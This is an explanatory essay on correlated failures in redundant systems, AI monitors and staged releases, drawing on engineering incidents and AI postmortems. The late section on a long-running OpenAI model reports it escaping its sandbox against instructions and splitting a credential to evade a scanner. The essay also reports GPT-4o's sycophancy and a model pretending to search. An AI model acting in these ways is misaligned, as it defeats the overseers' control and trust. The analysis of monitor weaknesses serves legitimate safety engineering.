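The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's angle and motion. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby. Both had the same hardware and software, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

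The software came from Ariane 4. One of its calculations, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4's early path had kept the number small, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The standby unit hit the error and shut down, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

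The units shut down because their specification required it after any software error. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, so in Kopetz's terms the fault hypothesis left out design faults. Shutting down a broken unit makes sense if its twin is healthy, but here both units were physically healthy and the rule switched off both. One correction in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) was that a processor should no longer shut down when it detects a fault.

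A similar failure disrupted British air traffic on 28 August 2023. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the Civil Aviation Authority, traces it to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected a waypoint with the code DVL, for Deauville in France. But DVL in the original plan meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The system stopped to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped as well. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

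The main and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, in line with Lala and Harper's advice, but they ran the same software. NATS, the air traffic control company, and its supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures and broken connections. NATS reported in its own investigation that the software had processed over 15 million flight plans in five years without causing a delay.

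The flight plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again. They needed more than four hours and the supplier's help to remove the plan. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the primary.

Manual entry kept working because it was a different kind of process from the one it replaced. Staff could type in only about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 in a busy period, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. But the CAA's panel heard of no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

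### Why separate teams don't make failures independent

One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. NATS uses different software in parallel for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely.

The mathematics of why this may disappoint comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programs that different programmers might write for one specification. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives:

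P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if essentially every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Even if the teams work in complete isolation, their programs will tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody.

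Suppose 90% of versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and only 0.1% fail on each of the rest.

| | Hard inputs (1%) | Other inputs (99%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00999 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.81 | 0.000001 | 0.0081 |
| At least two of three fail | 0.972 | 0.000003 | 0.0097 |

Both versions fail on about 81 inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.00999 squared, or about one in 10,000. A majority vote among three versions barely improves on a single version. With enough versions, the vote does slightly worse than a single version, because the majority fails on practically every hard input and the failure rate approaches 1%.

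The effect is still large when no input is that hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, at most 10% of versions fail on any input, and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the proportions of versions that fail, because nobody had yet measured them.

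### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on this question. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran every version on the same million simulated cases.

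Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The shared faults the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities hadn't prevented them. The researchers didn't think the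 specification had caused them either.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They thought the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual. In their own later experiment, which used a stricter process, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

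Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test for independence, because faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause both to fail on the same input. A NASA-led group tested for independence on 20 versions, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected it. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because one of the critics was in the group.

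Another objection has more force for systems that can stop safely. A critic argued that an N-version system goes wrong only if the versions give the *same* wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a program that must keep an aircraft flying, but Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the lights red when their outputs differed. The accounts department can usually stop safely too, because an invoice can wait for a clerk.

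Redundancy still helped in the experiment. A single version failed on 0.07% of cases on average and a group of three on 0.004%, a 17-fold improvement, though independent failures would have brought the rate down to about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they tested. Testing may not be able to establish whether a given set of versions is good enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates aviation requires. At one failure in a billion hours, a single system would run for about 114,000 years on average between failures.

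### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Different models can also replace the separate programming teams, with one model acting as a backup or monitor for another. Several researchers have measured how much the models' mistakes overlap.

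*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 on a second and 20 on a set of résumés. For the two sets of test results, it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four choices, models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Two models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Meta had built one of them, which could also process images, on a text-only model closely related to the other.

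Models agreed more often in their mistakes when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes, so the models that seem best qualified to be monitors are also the most likely to share the errors they are supposed to catch. But more accurate models make fewer errors. If a model fails on 20% of inputs and its monitor misses 40% of those failures, there are uncaught failures on 8% of inputs. If a more accurate model fails on 5% of inputs and its monitor misses 70% of those failures, the figure is only 3.5%, even though the second monitor catches a smaller share of failures.

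Models from different developers may still fail on the same inputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data, the average was 0.78. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3.

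The practical cost shows up when someone averages the forecasts. For *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r*:

variance of the average error / variance of one forecaster's error = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Consulting three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only 15%, while consulting three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%. The comparison is rough because the range of correlations for people comes from earlier research. Some of the correlation may also come from the events, since a surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

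*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at models that judge other models. It introduces a measure of similarity based on how much models' mistakes overlap on the same questions, adjusted for chance. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased. A judge that is similar to the model it scores could approve a bad answer because it would have made the same mistake.

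Shared training data is a plausible cause of correlated errors, since developers use much of the same public text. But similar training methods, or questions that would mislead almost anyone, could produce the same correlation. The cause matters because a company could look for a model trained on different data but can't do much about a misleading invoice.

### Checks that fail on different inputs

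Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning also suggests what a better monitor would look like. If the model and its monitor come from different processes, each has its own θ, and the chance that both fail is:

E[θ_model × θ_monitor] = E[θ_model] × E[θ_monitor] + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both, and it can be negative if different inputs are hard for each. Suppose the monitor has the same failure rates as the versions in the table, but its hard 1% of inputs doesn't overlap with the model's. The chance that both fail drops from 0.0081 to about 0.00002, a fifth of what it would be if their failures were independent. So a monitor needn't be more accurate than the model it monitors if it has different weaknesses.

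The payment service's account check and the assistant fail on different inputs. A persuasive line in an email may mislead the assistant, and quite possibly a second model reading the same email, but it can't affect a program that only compares two account numbers. That program fails when the company's records are wrong, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is. The same reasoning supports Sha's proposal to back up complicated controllers with simple ones.

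If a clerk changes those records because of the same email, the assistant and the check fail together, so the phone call to the supplier also helps keep them independent. The department may still want a second model to look for oddities that no rule covers, such as an invoice for goods nobody ordered. That model would be more useful if it worked from the order and delivery records rather than the assistant's summary.

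More testing won't necessarily expose shared weaknesses. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. If so, using a language model to write tests for its own monitor would be a poor way to find what both the model and the monitor miss.

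The correlations between models on exam questions and forecasts don't show how often a particular monitor would miss a particular assistant's errors. The department would have to measure that directly, using errors the assistant really made. Suppose the monitor catches 95 out of 100 wrong payments that engineers planted as a test, but only 60 out of 100 that the assistant made. If the assistant gets 1% of invoices wrong, then 0.4% of invoices lead to an undetected error, eight times the 0.05% that engineers would estimate from the planted errors. To find the real errors, the engineers would again need the warehouse's delivery records, because an invoice that both models got wrong in the same way looks just like one that both got right.

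## Can a limited release reveal a rare failure?

A software company may give a new release of its assistant to 1% of customers first, hoping to find errors that both the assistant and its monitor miss. That hope is reasonable for common errors, but whether the release reveals rare ones depends on how many requests those customers send and whether anyone notices the errors.

### The arithmetic of a trial

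Suppose each request has a probability *p* of triggering a failure, independently of the others. One request passes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(at least one failure in *n* requests) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Consider a service that handles ten million requests a day and fails in a context that turns up once per million requests.

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Average failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Time for a 95% chance |
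|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 30 days |
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 6 days |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 2.5 | 92% | 29 hours |
| 100% | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 7 hours |

A team that tries the release on 1% of traffic for a day will probably miss a fault that will cause about ten failures a day after full release.

The last column comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*pn*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *n* must be about 3/*p*. By the same reasoning, a team that has seen no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean first day at 1% therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 300 failures a day after full release.

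The rule can help a company decide how long each stage should last. The 2,000 customers with the accounts assistant send 100,000 invoices a day, and the first 20 customers send 1,000 of them. If the company will tolerate one wrong payment in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment, which would take 30 days with the first group. It could also reach that total with ten days at 1% of customers and four at 5%. But if it will tolerate only one in 100,000, the first group would need 300 days, and by then the company would probably want to move to another model.

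### Why the real chance is often lower

The formula assumes that triggering requests are scattered at random, but one customer may send them all. Suppose the ten daily failures all come from a company with an unusual invoice template. If the service chooses 1% of customers at random, it has a 99% chance of missing this company, and extending the trial to 30 days doesn't help. Choosing a new 1% every day would raise the chance of including the company at least once to 26%, but engineers would find it harder to follow slow failures, such as a duplicate payment a week later.

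The first users may also differ from later ones. Choosing them at random reduces this difference, but a trial early in the quarter still won't include end-of-quarter invoices. Thieves may not study a new release until enough companies use it.

Finally, people may not notice a failure. If they notice each one with probability *d*, the chance of detecting at least one is:

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If monitoring detects only one failure in ten, a trial that would otherwise need 30 days has to last 300. Let *p* be the rate of failures and *d* the fraction detected. A trial with no detected failures puts a limit on *pd*, the rate of detected failures, but is much weaker evidence about *p*. If the monitor tends to miss the same errors as the assistant, *d* may be close to zero.

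### When the harmful change reached everyone at once

The configuration file that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers on 19 July 2024 contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

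CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for this type of rule, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, and when the software tried to check it, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

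CrowdStrike concluded that it should release each set of rules in stages. A staged release would almost certainly have caught this fault, and a hundred test computers should have been plenty, because the crash came the next time Windows reported a common kind of communication between programs. But several earlier sets of rules had run on customers' computers without exposing the miscount, because none of them used the 21st input. The safe use of one configuration file is therefore little evidence that the next is safe if the next exercises different code.

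Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is harder to classify because Google had staged part of the change. According to Google's incident report, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Google had released new code region by region to check customers' quotas. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. When somebody later entered a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the quota software crashed in every region. Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products all returned errors, according to the copy of the report in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*.

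According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that the issue "would have been caught in staging" if its engineers had put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time. That claim is plausible, but if engineers had turned the flag on everywhere before anyone entered a policy with blank fields, the same outage would have followed.

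Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had also staged the change that started its outage on 18 November 2025. Its engineers were gradually updating permissions on a group of databases. Every five minutes, a query on those databases produced a file that helped Cloudflare identify bots. According to Cloudflare's review, the query produced bad data only when it ran on an updated part of the group. The bad file was twice the usual size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network (Cloudflare's review, quoted in Willison, 2025).

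Although the update was gradual, the whole network failed, recovered when the query produced a good file, and then failed again. Cloudflare found this very unusual for an internal error.

Google and Cloudflare each released one change in stages, but not the data that triggered or carried the failure. A staged release of an assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the new release runs for only 20 customers but can add entries to a list of approved suppliers that all 2,000 customers share. One bad entry could then affect customers who are still on the old release. To limit the damage, the new release's outputs also have to be confined to those 20 customers.

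### When the warning signs were there

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a limited trial before the launch, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, as did most of the automated tests, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because the trial users seemed to like it.

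The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This failure wasn't rare, so the size of the trial was probably not the problem. People often like being agreed with, and a trial that measures what they like can count sycophancy as an improvement. A trial with ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. These ratings had probably pushed the model towards sycophancy, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of evidence, much as a monitor can share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

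OpenAI also reported that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. If so, testing each change separately couldn't have revealed it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block launches over concerns it can't fully measure.

Anthropic's difficulties in August and September 2025 involved faults in the software and hardware setup that runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped:

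- From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer contexts, which made the answers worse.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally made the models produce the wrong characters, such as Thai script in an English answer.
- New code released around the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The software could then discard the most likely next piece of text. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

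The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic ordinarily releases changes to small "canary" groups first, but didn't say in its review whether it had done so for each of these changes. The 0.8% was an accident rather than a planned trial, but the incident is still comparable to OpenAI's because users had been reporting worse answers since early August.

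Anthropic found those reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for example, that users complain about 5% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. Engineers would need about 2.4 million answers in each of two groups before that difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If 16% were misrouted, the rate would be 5.8%, and about 6,000 answers in each group would be enough.

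Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The harm was clustered, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average, while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such evaluations could detect a fault that a routine change introduces long after a release has passed its trial.

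### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Limited release has also worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring and found failures that its tests before deployment had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which were to submit results to a public code repository. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission.

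In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's controls had mostly checked single actions, so they were poorly suited to catching a plan spread over many steps.

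OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

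This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures nobody had thought to test for. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions its staff ran or how often the model misbehaved. Even a small number of long sessions may give the model many chances to fail. If each action independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure, a session of 10,000 actions would have about a 1% chance of containing one, and 300 such sessions would have about a 95% chance.

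Limiting the users didn't fully limit the effects, either. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries credited it. The result was harmless in this case, but when an agent can reach the internet, the number of people using it is a poor measure of how far its effects can spread.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

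An ordinary test records only whether each request produced a failure. A model's output can vary for the same request, so engineers can learn more by estimating how likely each request is to produce a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than their tests.

If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a failure, then:

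P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every request is equally risky. A few very risky requests often account for much of the total risk, so the researchers tried to predict how risky the worst requests would become as the total number of requests grew.

Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern, which is easiest to see in powers of ten. Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred fails once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest in a thousand fails once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third. They assume it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then fail about once in 60 attempts, even though a tester who ran each of the first thousand requests once would probably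 have seen no failures. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

One test of this method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models that are now old. When 900 requests were used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts for the single riskiest request, over a wider range of test sizes, were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast, a team that has seen no failures would have little idea whether to expect one next week or next year.

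OpenAI uses a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They then count failures of each type. No user sees the new answers, and the conversations contain few of the cues that let a model recognise a test. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several GPT-5 model releases.

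OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a model will fail after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of failure whose rate changed by at least half between models, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so for 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

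For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. It usually did better on the failures whose rates changed a lot, which matter most. But engineers don't know before release which failures those will be, so they can't use the method only for those.

Replaying conversations has the same difficulty with rare failures as a small release. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, the same as a 1% release on its first day in the earlier example. The approach of Jones and colleagues can extrapolate to rarer failures, but only if the trend continues and future requests resemble the tested ones. Neither method would have helped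 much with a fault like Google's, where the trigger was a kind of input the new code had never received.

### Which failures a staged release catches

A staged release is very good at catching frequent, obvious failures, such as CrowdStrike's crash, provided the first users trigger them. Before engineers reverse the change, a 1% release causes about a hundredth as many of these failures as a full release would.

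A limited release helps less when failures are rare and occur independently. If people notice one failure in ten, an average of ten will happen before anyone notices, whatever the size of the release. With the one-in-a-million fault, that takes about 100 days at 1% and one day at full release. The smaller release mainly reduces the number of failures after someone notices. If engineers need another day to respond, about ten more failures occur at full release but only 0.1 at 1%, so the smaller release cuts the total from about 20 to about 10.

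A slower release can't reduce the total number of failures much further, because people need the remaining failures to discover the problem. Better detection would reduce how many they need. If people noticed every failure, the average would fall from ten to one. The trial counted sycophancy as a success, so the company would have to change what it measures before a slower release could help with a failure like that.

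Some failures are unacceptable even once. If the assistant sends a large payment to a thief in one of every million requests, a slow release delays the first theft but doesn't make any request safer. The delay is useful if the company uses the time to add a safeguard, such as the account check, which would block the payment whenever the assistant attempted it.
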